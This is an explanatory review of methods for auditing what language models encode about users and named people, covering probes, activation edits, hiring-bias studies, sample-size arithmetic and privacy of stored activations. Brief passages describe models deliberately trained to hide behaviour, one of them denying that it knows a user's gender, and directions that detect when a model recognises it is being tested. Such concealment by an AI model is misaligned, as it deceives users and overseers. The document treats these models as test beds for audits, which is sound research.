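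Any large enough edit can change an output, so the auditor also needs a comparison. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a four-step test. The researcher checks that the model encodes the property, removes it, and sees whether performance falls more than it does after removing the same amount of random information. Finally, the researcher adds the property back, which should restore most of the performance. Barez and colleagues caution that this only works if the removal is clean, since an imperfect edit makes any change in behaviour hard to interpret.

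### Hiring decisions with realistic details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used affine editing to reduce bias in hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names and pronouns to signal a Black or White man or woman, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement of principles.

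In this simple setting, the racial gap in interview rates was at most 2 percentage points in every model, averaged over the four instructions. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The gap grew to between 6 and 9 points in the three commercial models and reached almost 12 in one open model. The gaps that appeared favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

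The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's text, so those passages don't seem to explain them. The racial gap disappeared when the prompt asked for a short explanation before the answer, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender.

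For the open models, Karvonen and Marks computed a race direction and a gender direction from a separate set of artificial scenarios. They then set every activation to the midpoint along both directions, in every layer and at every token. The table below shows the results with Meta's company details, in percentage points. The "worst case" columns give the largest gap for any single instruction after editing, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

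| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Worst case, race | Worst case, gender | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 5.4 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 | −0.1 |

The paper's abstract reports remaining bias of "typically under 1%, always below 2.5%". This is true of the averages across instructions, but averaging partly cancels gaps in opposite directions. After editing, Mistral favoured White candidates by 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points under two instructions and Black candidates by 0.9 and 1.8 points under the others. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each group had only about 222 decisions per instruction, so one decision changes a group's rate by 0.45 points.

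The edit also changed how many people got interviews. In Mistral, the rate for White candidates stayed at about 33%, while the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%. In Gemma 3 12B, both rates rose to 67%, from 48% for White candidates and 59% for Black candidates. If the edit had only removed the difference in treatment, we'd expect the new rate to lie between the two old ones. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but the edit must have done something else in Gemma 3 12B. Plain removal was worse and left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

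The researchers also tested an indirect cue by replacing the names on the résumés with membership in an alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. Two of the open models favoured the Black candidates by 7.6 points on average. Editing along the same directions reduced the average gap to 2.2 points or less in all four models.

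A college can also signal prestige or region. But the researchers had derived the directions from other data, so the reduction suggests that much of the college's effect passed through something the model also associates with race.

### Race cues in toxic text and clinical notes

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched for the neurons behind such effects in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used toxic statements that a language model had written about minorities, and sentences from real clinical notes. For each group, they trained a probe and selected neurons in the last four layers whose output directions nearly matched the probe's. Then they checked which words each neuron promotes.

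Some of the neurons promoted the names of groups, while others promoted Chinese surnames, Caribbean countries or, for Native Americans, words like "colonial". When the clinical notes mentioned only a patient's language or country, the probe direction for White patients promoted "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language among White patients in the data. Removing that direction to stop a model from using race would also remove information about Russia.

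To test whether the selected neurons affect the output, Hu and colleagues first asked the models to name a patient's race from these indirect cues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times, and Mistral labelled 16 White patients as Black. They then reversed the neurons' effect and amplified it by a factor of 5, 10 or 20.

Editing the neurons found through explicit racial terms eliminated each model's most common wrong label. At a factor of 5, all of Qwen's answers became correct, as did about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. Editing the neurons found through indirect cues removed only part of the bias. In Llama, the neurons for indirect Asian cues were more active than those for explicit terms, so the most active neurons weren't the most influential. When the factor was raised to 20, Qwen gave no usable label in 63% of cases, and the higher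 factors made Mistral more likely to answer "Asian".

These success rates cover only patients whom the models had misclassified, so they don't measure how many correct answers the edits would make wrong. The models also had to give the patient's race, and a neuron that promotes the word "Asian" will affect that answer. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or a treatment, and they ran no interventions on the toxic statements. They conclude that changing a few neurons isn't enough to control the bias, because the information is spread over many.

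### How training changes the readout

A model can start using information differently even if the information it encodes hardly changes. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using German texts written by people or by AI. The median probe separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.83 on short chat messages, 0.97 on newspaper articles and above 0.99 on textbook summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well, so the cues were easy to find.

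The models' own answers were much worse. Laubrock measured how strongly each model preferred "AI" to "human" as its next word and found that post-training reduced accuracy in 14 of 18 comparisons. Gemma 3 12B's AUC on the textbook summaries fell from 0.88 to 0.69. Qwen3's AUC on the newspaper articles fell from 0.40 to 0.24, so it usually preferred "AI" more strongly when a person had written the text. A general tendency to answer "human" can't explain these drops, because it would affect all texts alike.

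Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training fixed their answers.

To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models as the models judged the textbook summaries. From layer 14 of 32 onwards, activations at the question and the answer cue carried the difference between the versions, and those at the text carried none of it. In earlier layers, the text's activations contributed in one of the two models. Fine-tuning had mostly changed how the models use information about the text when they process the question.

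A small amount of training data can determine the direction of such a change. Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. The model's answers improved on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its answers on the chat messages became the opposite of the truth.

None of this involves personal attributes, but it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that post-training increases the effect of gender and race on hiring. An auditor who finds that a model encodes gender without using it should repeat the test after every update, even if the probe's score hasn't changed.

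### Three ways an edit can mislead

An edit can push activations outside their normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first number of one activation, (1, 0), with the second number of another, (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a pathway that the model never uses on real text, and the output may still match the researcher's prediction.

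Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect when an edit to a model's activations changes the output only through a pathway that is normally inactive. They planted pathways in four language models and kept them inactive on all the test prompts, so they knew which edits worked only because of a planted pathway. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". On this task, two common measures of how far an edited activation lies from normal ones did worse than guessing, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. The misleading edits were often closer to normal activations than the genuine edits were.

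Liu and Chen's test holds every later neuron within its usual range and checks whether the edit still works. It detected most misleading edits when individual neurons left their range, but often missed them when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. Misleading edits may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. But the share was about 30% in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers had made the search avoid the direction that the model normally uses.

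A direction can also carry several attributes. In the two-number example, suppose the first number tracks years of experience. Removing the gender direction from (10, 5) gives (4, −3), so the activation now indicates 4 years of experience instead of 10. If the model then rejects the candidate, the cause could be the change to gender or the change to experience. Comparing the edit with edits along random directions helps only partly, because a random direction is unlikely to carry experience. A better check is whether the edit also changes the model's answers to questions about experience that have nothing to do with gender.

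Backup pathways cause the opposite error, making an attribute look unimportant when the model uses it. Suppose a model rejects an applicant whenever either of two components signals a disability. Switching off either component alone changes nothing, but switching off both does. In real models, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers switched off one attention layer, another increased its effect to compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites work that traces part of this compensation to the rescaling between layers. Editing all layers at once, as Karvonen and Marks did, makes a backup less likely to restore the attribute but also makes damage to the model more likely.

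### What a null result shows

If swapping a cue doesn't change a model's answers, that result holds only for the prompts the auditor tested. For example, the models Karvonen and Marks tested appeared fair until the prompt mentioned the company Meta.

The finding also depends on the sample size. Suppose an auditor compares 222 pairs of résumés, and the decision changes with the name in 20 of them, 10 in each direction. The measured gap is zero, but its 95% confidence interval extends about 3.9 percentage points either way, so the model could still have a meaningful bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 48,048 pairs of male and female résumés per model. With the same share of changed decisions, a sample of that size would narrow the interval to about 0.3 points either way.

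A null result after an edit is harder to interpret. The model may not use the attribute, the edit may have missed some of the information, or another part of the model may have compensated for the edit. The auditor should check that a new probe trained on the edited activations cannot recover the attribute, and that the same procedure changes the output when applied to an attribute known to affect it. If both checks succeed, the auditor can conclude that information along this direction had no effect larger than the margin of error on this output in these contexts, but not that the model ignores the attribute.

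Comparing the two kinds of test helps explain why the output changes. If mentioning softball still shifts the career advice after the auditor removes the gender direction, and a new probe finds no gender information in the edited activations, the more likely explanation is that the model associates the sport directly with certain jobs.

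## Designing an audit and checking its reliability

An audit should start with a claim that could turn out to be false. "The chatbot is sexist" is too vague to test. For the softball player, a testable claim would be that this version of the chatbot infers the gender of users who haven't stated it, and that the inference changes which of two careers it recommends. The auditor needs a probe to test the first half and an intervention to test the second. The auditor should also decide how small an effect would still matter, such as a difference of 3 percentage points in how often the model recommends medicine, because the number of texts needed depends on it.

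### Choosing labels, texts and layers

A probe learns whatever the labels record. In hospital data, "race" may be what the patient reported or what a receptionist entered. Wrong labels also make a probe look less accurate than it is. If two groups are the same size and 10% of the labels in each are wrong, a probe that identifies everyone correctly gets an AUC of 0.90 rather than 1.

The texts should resemble the messages the chatbot receives, not sentences like "I'm a woman and I play chess". The auditor divides the texts into a training set for fitting the probe, a validation set for choosing the layer and settings, and a test set for a single final measurement. All of one person's messages belong in the same set, because otherwise the probe can succeed by recognising that person's habits.

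There is no standard layer to use. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) tested every layer of two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT. When only 30% of the sentences mentioned the attribute, the last layer was never the best, and in five of eight cases the best was layer 1 or 2. Trying every layer is therefore sensible, as long as the auditor compares them on the validation texts.

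The wording of the training texts can matter even more. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers find such a direction by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, giving 36 combinations, and kept the task text the same in all of them.

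In four Qwen2.5 models, one combination of prompts gave a correlation of 0.94 between score and model size, which suggested that larger models recognise tests better. Changing only the ordinary prompt changed the correlation to −0.82. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks were nearly identical, while directions from different wordings were about 68° apart. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores.

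The same could happen with a gender direction that comes from a single pair of sentences, such as "I'm a woman" and "I'm a man". More texts with the same wording wouldn't help much, so the auditor should use many wordings and report the score for each. Noël also found that details that published descriptions leave out, such as which tokens to average over, accounted for 27.5% of the variation, so the written plan should include them too.

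### Controls for false alarms

A probe can do well on new texts without detecting the intended attribute. For example, if the same first names occur in the training and test messages, a flexible probe could memorise the gender label for each name, even if the activations encoded the names but not gender.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in all sentences, so "dog" might count as a verb throughout. Grammar is no help with such labels, and a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

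| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network could memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

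Selectivity is only a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language tasks because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

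A bigger problem for audits is that random labels don't show whether a probe detects an attribute or a topic correlated with it. Suppose women wrote 80 of 100 messages about nursing and 20 of 100 messages about engineering. A probe that detects only the topic would get 80% of genders right. If each message were given a random gender instead, it would get about 50%, so its selectivity would be 30 points, which is high.

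A better control here shuffles the real labels within each topic. Nursing still has 80 "women" and engineering 20, but which people get those labels is now random. The topic detector again gets 80%, so its selectivity is zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict success from a model's activations partway through its reasoning. Success rates differ from one position to the next, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat a control with labels shuffled within each position.

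Shuffling works only for topics that the auditor has thought of. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) therefore adds a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the texts. Braun wanted to detect whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training, and required two sets of questions that a reader couldn't tell apart. An auditor of personal attributes can't require this, because a model can infer a user's gender only if the text contains clues. But the auditor can use a classifier that counts words, or the static word vectors from the test of world maps, to see how much of a probe's score is possible without the language model.

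Such corrections add uncertainty. Braun's one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong in 0.75% of cases. That calculation treated the correction for surface differences as exact. When Braun included the correction's uncertainty, the p-value rose to 0.0745, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Why a probe can miss an attribute

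Low scores can be just as misleading. Hai and Li describe an auditor who probes the same model for gender on three sets of sentences. The probe's AUC is 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", 0.70 on a realistic corpus where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer cues. An auditor who ran only the last test might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't encode gender.

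Much of the drop follows from the definition of AUC, which is the chance that a random text from one group scores above a random text from the other. Suppose 30% of the texts in each group contain an unmistakable cue. In a random pair, at least one text contains a cue 51% of the time, which is enough to put the pair in the right order. In the other 49% of pairs, the probe does no better than chance. The best possible AUC is therefore 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755.

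With weaker cues, the limit also depends on how far apart the groups' activations are. Hai and Li measure this separation, *s*, as the distance between the two groups' centres relative to the spread within each group. If α is the share of texts with a cue and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, the highest possible AUC is

α²Φ(*s*/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

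They tested this on gender, race, religion and age in six models, including GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B. When every sentence contained an explicit marker, all 24 probes had an AUC of 1.000. When 30% of sentences did, the AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, slightly below the limit of 0.755, as we'd expect from probes trained on only a few hundred sentences.

The shape of the data can also hide an attribute from a linear probe. If activations lie on a curved surface, a linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between groups. Opposite points on a sphere of radius 1 are 3.14 apart along the surface but 2 apart in a straight line. Hai and Li confirmed this limit on artificial data, but they could only roughly estimate the curvature in language models. Nonlinear probes didn't improve the weak audits. On real activations, their AUCs were typically lower than those of linear probes, by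 a median of 0.068 for one type and 0.015 for another.

Text without an explicit marker can still contain information about the attribute, although the theory assumes it contains none. A gender probe trained only on explicit markers could separate stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations in the supposedly neutral sentences, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.87. Counting explicit mentions in real messages will therefore understate how much information about the attribute they contain.

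### How many texts an audit needs

A probe that detects nothing has an AUC of 0.5 on average, but individual tests vary around that. With *n*₁ texts from one group and *n*₂ from the other, the standard error is

√((*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₂)).

With 50 texts from each group, the standard error is √(101/30,000), or about 0.058. An AUC of 0.55 is less than one standard error above 0.5, and a useless probe would score at least that high about one time in five. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an AUC of at least 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.058 = 0.595. If the true AUC is 0.55, an audit of this size will miss the effect nearly four times in five.

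To detect a true AUC of 0.55 in 80% of audits, the auditor needs about

(1.645 + 0.842)² / (3 × 0.05²) ≈ 825

test texts, half from each group, in addition to the training texts. The 1.645 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Combining this with the formula for the highest possible AUC gives the following requirements:

| Share of texts with a cue | Highest AUC, very clear cues | Test texts needed | Highest AUC, weak cues (*s* = 1) | Test texts needed |
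|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | under 10 | 0.76 | 31 |
| 30% | 0.755 | 32 | 0.58 | 311 |
| 5% | 0.55 | 867 | 0.51 | about 10,900 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for everyday conversations, where few messages hint at something like the user's religion. A real probe falls short of the highest possible AUC, so it needs even more texts.

Some auditors reuse their texts through cross-validation, in which each text takes a turn in the test set. Hai and Li estimate that this roughly doubles the number of texts needed, because the scores are no longer independent. When they averaged over five random splits of the same data as if these were separate experiments, they got false alarms on pure noise 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%.

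Because of the same standard error, the auditor shouldn't use the test data to choose the layer. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which encodes the attribute, and the auditor tests each with 100 texts and reports the best score. If the scores were independent, the best would average about 0.62, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model encodes the attribute. Scores from neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but the reported score is still biased upward.

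### Intervening and reporting the result

If the probe passes its controls, the auditor can swap cues in the input and edit the activations to test whether the attribute changes the output. The auditor should also use the validation data to choose the direction, layers and strength of the edit, because otherwise they can keep increasing the strength until something changes.

An audit report should list every attribute, layer and wording the auditor tried, including those that showed nothing. In 24 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. A reader who sees only the one positive result can't take the other 23 tests into account.

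For the softball player's chatbot, a useful finding, with invented numbers, might read: "On 2,000 messages from users who hadn't stated their gender, the probe had an AUC of 0.71 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.73), compared with 0.60 after we shuffled labels within topics. Removing the gender direction reduced the gap in career recommendations from 9 points to 4." The report would then give an interval for each gap and the results of the random edits. If the audit had used 100 messages and found nothing, the report should call the audit "underpowered", as Hai and Li recommend, rather than call the chatbot "unbiased".

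### Testing the method on a known secret

An auditor usually can't check a finding against the truth, because nobody knows everything that a model encodes. One solution is to plant a property in a model and test whether the audit method finds it. Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to tailor its answers to the user's gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. This model would be a good test for audits of user attributes.

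Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a planted property to test natural language autoencoders. They asked AI agents to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could read the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause of the misbehavior more often than agents with other tools, sometimes without access to the data that had caused it. The descriptions helped even though they often contain invented details.

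A fair test should also include models with nothing planted in them, because otherwise an auditor who reports a hidden property in every model would appear to succeed every time. Success on planted properties may also not carry over to those that arise in ordinary training. A researcher can plant a behaviour with a small amount of narrow training, while a link between nursing and women comes from millions of ordinary sentences and may be spread much more widely through the model.

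### A shared atlas of features

Sparse autoencoders are laborious to use in audits because each new model needs its own, with thousands of new features to label. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead train one sparse autoencoder on four models together. The result, which they call an atlas, has 65,536 features, each with its own direction in every model. To add a fifth model, they keep the features fixed and fit only the new model's directions.

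If *z* contains the strengths of the features for a text and *D* contains the new model's directions, the atlas approximates the new model's activation *h* as *Dz*. The remainder is

*r* = *h* − *Dz*.

For example, if the activation is (5, 2) and the atlas rebuilds it as (5, 0), the remainder is (0, 2). A second sparse autoencoder, trained on such remainders, is used to find features that the four reference models don't account for.

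Wu and Che tested this by planting three behaviours in Mistral and Qwen models: advertising a fictional dessert, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features of the remainder by how much more active they were when the behaviour appeared. A feature for the planted behaviour came first in all six runs. In Mistral, the best matching feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder came 12th, and the best from one trained on a pair of models came 9th. Wu and Che didn't repeat this comparison for Qwen. Suppressing the top six features stopped the planted behaviour completely in both models.

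A search for natural differences also found features in Qwen for law-and-order arguments and for restrictions on the media during unrest. Suppressing these features reduced the share of answers with a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42% and refusals on political questions from 100% to 64%. Answers to 100 questions about subjects such as recipes and code hardly changed.

The atlas can reveal how a model differs from its reference group, but a bias that all the models share will look normal. If all five models associate nurses with women, the association will be part of the atlas and won't appear in the remainder. The atlas also left 31% to 53% of the variation unexplained even in the reference models, so some remainders will contain variation it failed to capture as well as what makes the new model different.

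### Comparing a model with its training notes

An auditor can also compare a model's associations with those in its training data. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) did this for a language model trained on hospital notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and measured the probability the model assigned to words like "agitated" and "refused" for filling a gap. The audit didn't examine the model's activations.

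Soetan then compared each significant difference from White men with the word's frequency in the notes. In 21 of the 32 findings, the two went in opposite directions. For example, "requested" appears 8.46 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 4.49 times in notes about White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black men and women than for White men. Soetan concludes that most of the bias comes from the model rather than its training data.

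The comparison is a good idea, but the evidence is weak. The paper's tables list only 17 of the 32 findings. The p-values for "agitated" correspond to tests on about nine sentences, and those for "confused" to about five. Soetan reports that all 17 findings survived a correction for multiple testing. Two of them have p-values of 0.050, which could survive only if nearly every test were significant, so the correction apparently left out the non-significant tests.

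The word counts also seem to be tiny. All the rates for Asian patients are multiples of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which suggests that 4.76 is one occurrence in about 2,100 words. By the same reasoning, "agitated" occurs about six times in the notes about Black patients and "agreed" about seven times. With one fewer occurrence of each, four of the listed contradictions would become agreements.

ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT, which was trained on general text before it was trained on hospital notes. An association that is missing from the notes may come from that earlier training, so even a reliable contradiction between the model and the notes wouldn't show that the association arose without a source in its training text. An auditor could run the same test on the original BERT to separate the two explanations.

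### Who gets the activations

Anthropic could use natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release because it owns the model. Outside auditors of closed models depend on the developer for activations. A developer could let auditors submit texts and labels and return only a probe's scores, but the auditors would have to trust that the activations came from the model the public uses.

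Nobody can read a user's conversation in a list of thousands of numbers, but sharing a model's activations may still reveal private information. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, using a Llama model that summarises hospital stays. A hospital might store the model's vectors for search or monitoring and share them with staff or contractors who aren't allowed to read the notes. The researchers took two vectors for each patient, the activation at the last token of the prompt and the average over all its tokens, and trained probes to predict which of five racial groups the hospital had recorded.

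The groups were equally large, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. A linear probe was right about 32% of the time with the averaged vector and about 23% with the last token's vector. Telling the model to be neutral about demographics made almost no difference. Further training to remove race from the last token's vector reduced the probe's accuracy with that vector to 20.3%, but accuracy with the averaged vector stayed at about 32%. A hospital that tested only the last token's vector could wrongly conclude that the averaged vector was safe to share.

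The success with the first vector also depended on when training stopped. Liu and colleagues saved versions of the model during training and chose one by a rule they had set before looking at the test data. Among the versions where the probe's accuracy on the validation patients was at most 2.5 percentage points above chance, they picked the one with the best summaries. After 800 more training steps, the probe's accuracy was back up to 22.7%.

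At 32% accuracy, predictions are wrong for about two patients in three, so these vectors don't reliably reveal any one person's race. But other attributes may be easier to recover. Liu and colleagues found that the averaged vector remained highly predictive of recorded gender after similar training. An organisation that keeps activations for an audit should test the exact vectors it plans to store, and protect them as carefully as the text they came from.

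## Auditing what a model associates with a private person's name

People who want to know what a commercial chatbot associates with their name have to rely on its outputs, because they can't examine its activations. Asking it directly isn't very reliable, since the answer may change with the wording, and the model may refuse or make up a biography. It's better to compare many answers, or the probabilities behind them, with what the model produces for other names. This can show that a model links a name to a value such as a birthplace, but it's much harder to show why.

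### Ranking a true fact against false ones

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduced WikiMem, a collection of more than 5,000 sentence templates covering 243 properties of people from the public database Wikidata, including occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions. The auditor measures the probability the model assigns to a sentence such as "Anna Keller was born in Ulm". The auditor then replaces Ulm with each of 100 false birthplaces taken from other people's entries and checks whether the true one gets the highest probability.

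The measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of the sentence. If the model gives the two tokens of a place name probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, they contribute 0.69 + 2.30 ≈ 3.0. A lower total means the model gives the sentence a higher probability.

A ranking by NLL alone would favour places that are common in the training text, and places that fit the sound of the name. Staufer therefore calibrates the score for each value *v*:

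score(*v*) = [NLL(generic, *v*) − NLL(name, *v*)] − α × average of [NLL(generic, *v*) − NLL(similar name, *v*)]

"Generic" stands for a subject like "This person", and the average covers several lookalike names. Suppose an imaginary dentist called Anna Keller was born in Ulm, and the auditor tests three false birthplaces. The NLLs below leave out the name's own contribution, which is the same for every birthplace:

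| Birthplace | NLL, "This person" | NLL, similar names | NLL, Anna Keller | First bracket only | Full score (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| London | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Ulm (true) | 9.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Porto | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Munich has the lowest NLL for Anna Keller, and it still ranks first after the comparison with "This person", because a German name makes any German city more likely. The full score, which also includes the comparison with similar names, ranks Ulm first because Ulm is noticeably more likely for Anna Keller than for those names, while Munich is about as likely for them as for her.

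Staufer sets α to 1, which makes the generic terms cancel. The score is then the average NLL for the similar names minus the NLL for the real one (8.0 − 6.5 = 1.5 for Ulm), so it depends heavily on the choice of similar names. Staufer's examples for "Jane Doe" are "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". "Enaj" doesn't obviously sound like a woman's name, so the score could still partly reflect a guess that Jane is a woman. Real names with the same gender and origin would be a better comparison.

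### Web presence and model size

Staufer tested 15 models, with 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on 200 people from Wikidata. Half had a high web presence and half a low one, judged by the views, length and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles. The test used only five of the 243 properties (occupation, languages, birthplace, gender and citizenship), each in 11 phrasings.

Every model did better on the well-known people. Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true value first 38.8% of the time for them and 22.4% for the others. The link with model size is weaker:

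| Model | Success rate, lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no success (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.7% | 7 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.5% | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 18.3% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.5% | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.9% | 46 |

In three of the four families, the largest model did worse than a smaller one. The true value's lead over its closest rival, measured in standard deviations, grew more steadily with model size. Staufer concludes that larger models don't necessarily memorise more facts but encode them with more certainty.

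The rates also depend heavily on the definition of success. The paper describes its strict count inconsistently, first as the share of phrasings that succeed and then as a test that a fact passes only if every phrasing succeeds. If one successful phrasing is enough, Llama 3.1 8B passes for more than 80% of the facts about well-known people. This looser rule also makes success by chance more likely. A random ranking of 101 values puts the one true value first about 1% of the time, but in 11 independent tries this happens at least once about 10% of the time.

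Even the lesser-known people have Wikidata entries, so they are more public than most people. Three of the five properties (languages, gender and citizenship) are often easy to guess from a name, so the 22% success rate for lesser-known people is weaker evidence of memorised facts than it seems.

### A self-audit for closed models

WikiMem needs the probability a model assigns to a sentence the auditor supplies, but most commercial chatbots provide probabilities only for text they generate. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts the method for these models and builds it into LMP2, a browser tool that lets people check their own names. The tool covers 50 of the properties.

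The user of the tool LMP2 enters a person's full name and a true value for a property, such as "Leeds" for residence. LMP2 sends the model sentences that end with the first two letters of that value, such as "Anna Keller's residence is Le", and instructs it to return only the corrected last word. It repeats this with 20 random two-letter beginnings. With five phrasings, a property with one true value requires 5 × (1 + 20) = 105 queries. The tool then shows the most frequent answers and how strongly they converge on one value, labeled "confidence".

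For models that provide word probabilities, such as GPT-4o, LMP2 combines these with how often each answer appears. GPT-5, Grok-3 and Cohere's Command A gave no probabilities, so each answer counts as one vote. A vote is discarded if the model gives the same answer when "This person" replaces the name. For example, if 30 queries return "Leeds" for the name and 10 of those also return it for "This person", Leeds gets 20 votes. Staufer and Morehouse warn that the results for these models are less reliable, because a vote counts the same whether the answer was nearly certain or barely more likely than another.

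The researchers validated the method by comparing 100 famous people with 100 invented people. The invented names combine common first names and surnames, and the researchers could find no real person who matched them. The models can't have memorised facts about people who don't exist, so any answer about them must come from the name itself or from a general tendency in the model's answers. All eight models were more confident about the famous people, though the difference was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B.

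A model can be highly confident in a wrong answer. GPT-4o's confidence about famous people's net worth averaged 0.85, but only 1% of its selected answers were correct. Several models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number.

### What GPT-4o got right about everyday people

The user studies had 458 participants, all living in the European Union. Of these, 155 only answered a survey, and 303 used LMP2 with GPT-4o to check three properties each. They judged 45% of the model's top answers correct. For 11 of the 50 properties, the figure was at least 60%:

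| Property | Participants who checked it | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71% |
| Awards received | 3 | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 62% |
| Place of education | 10 | 60% |

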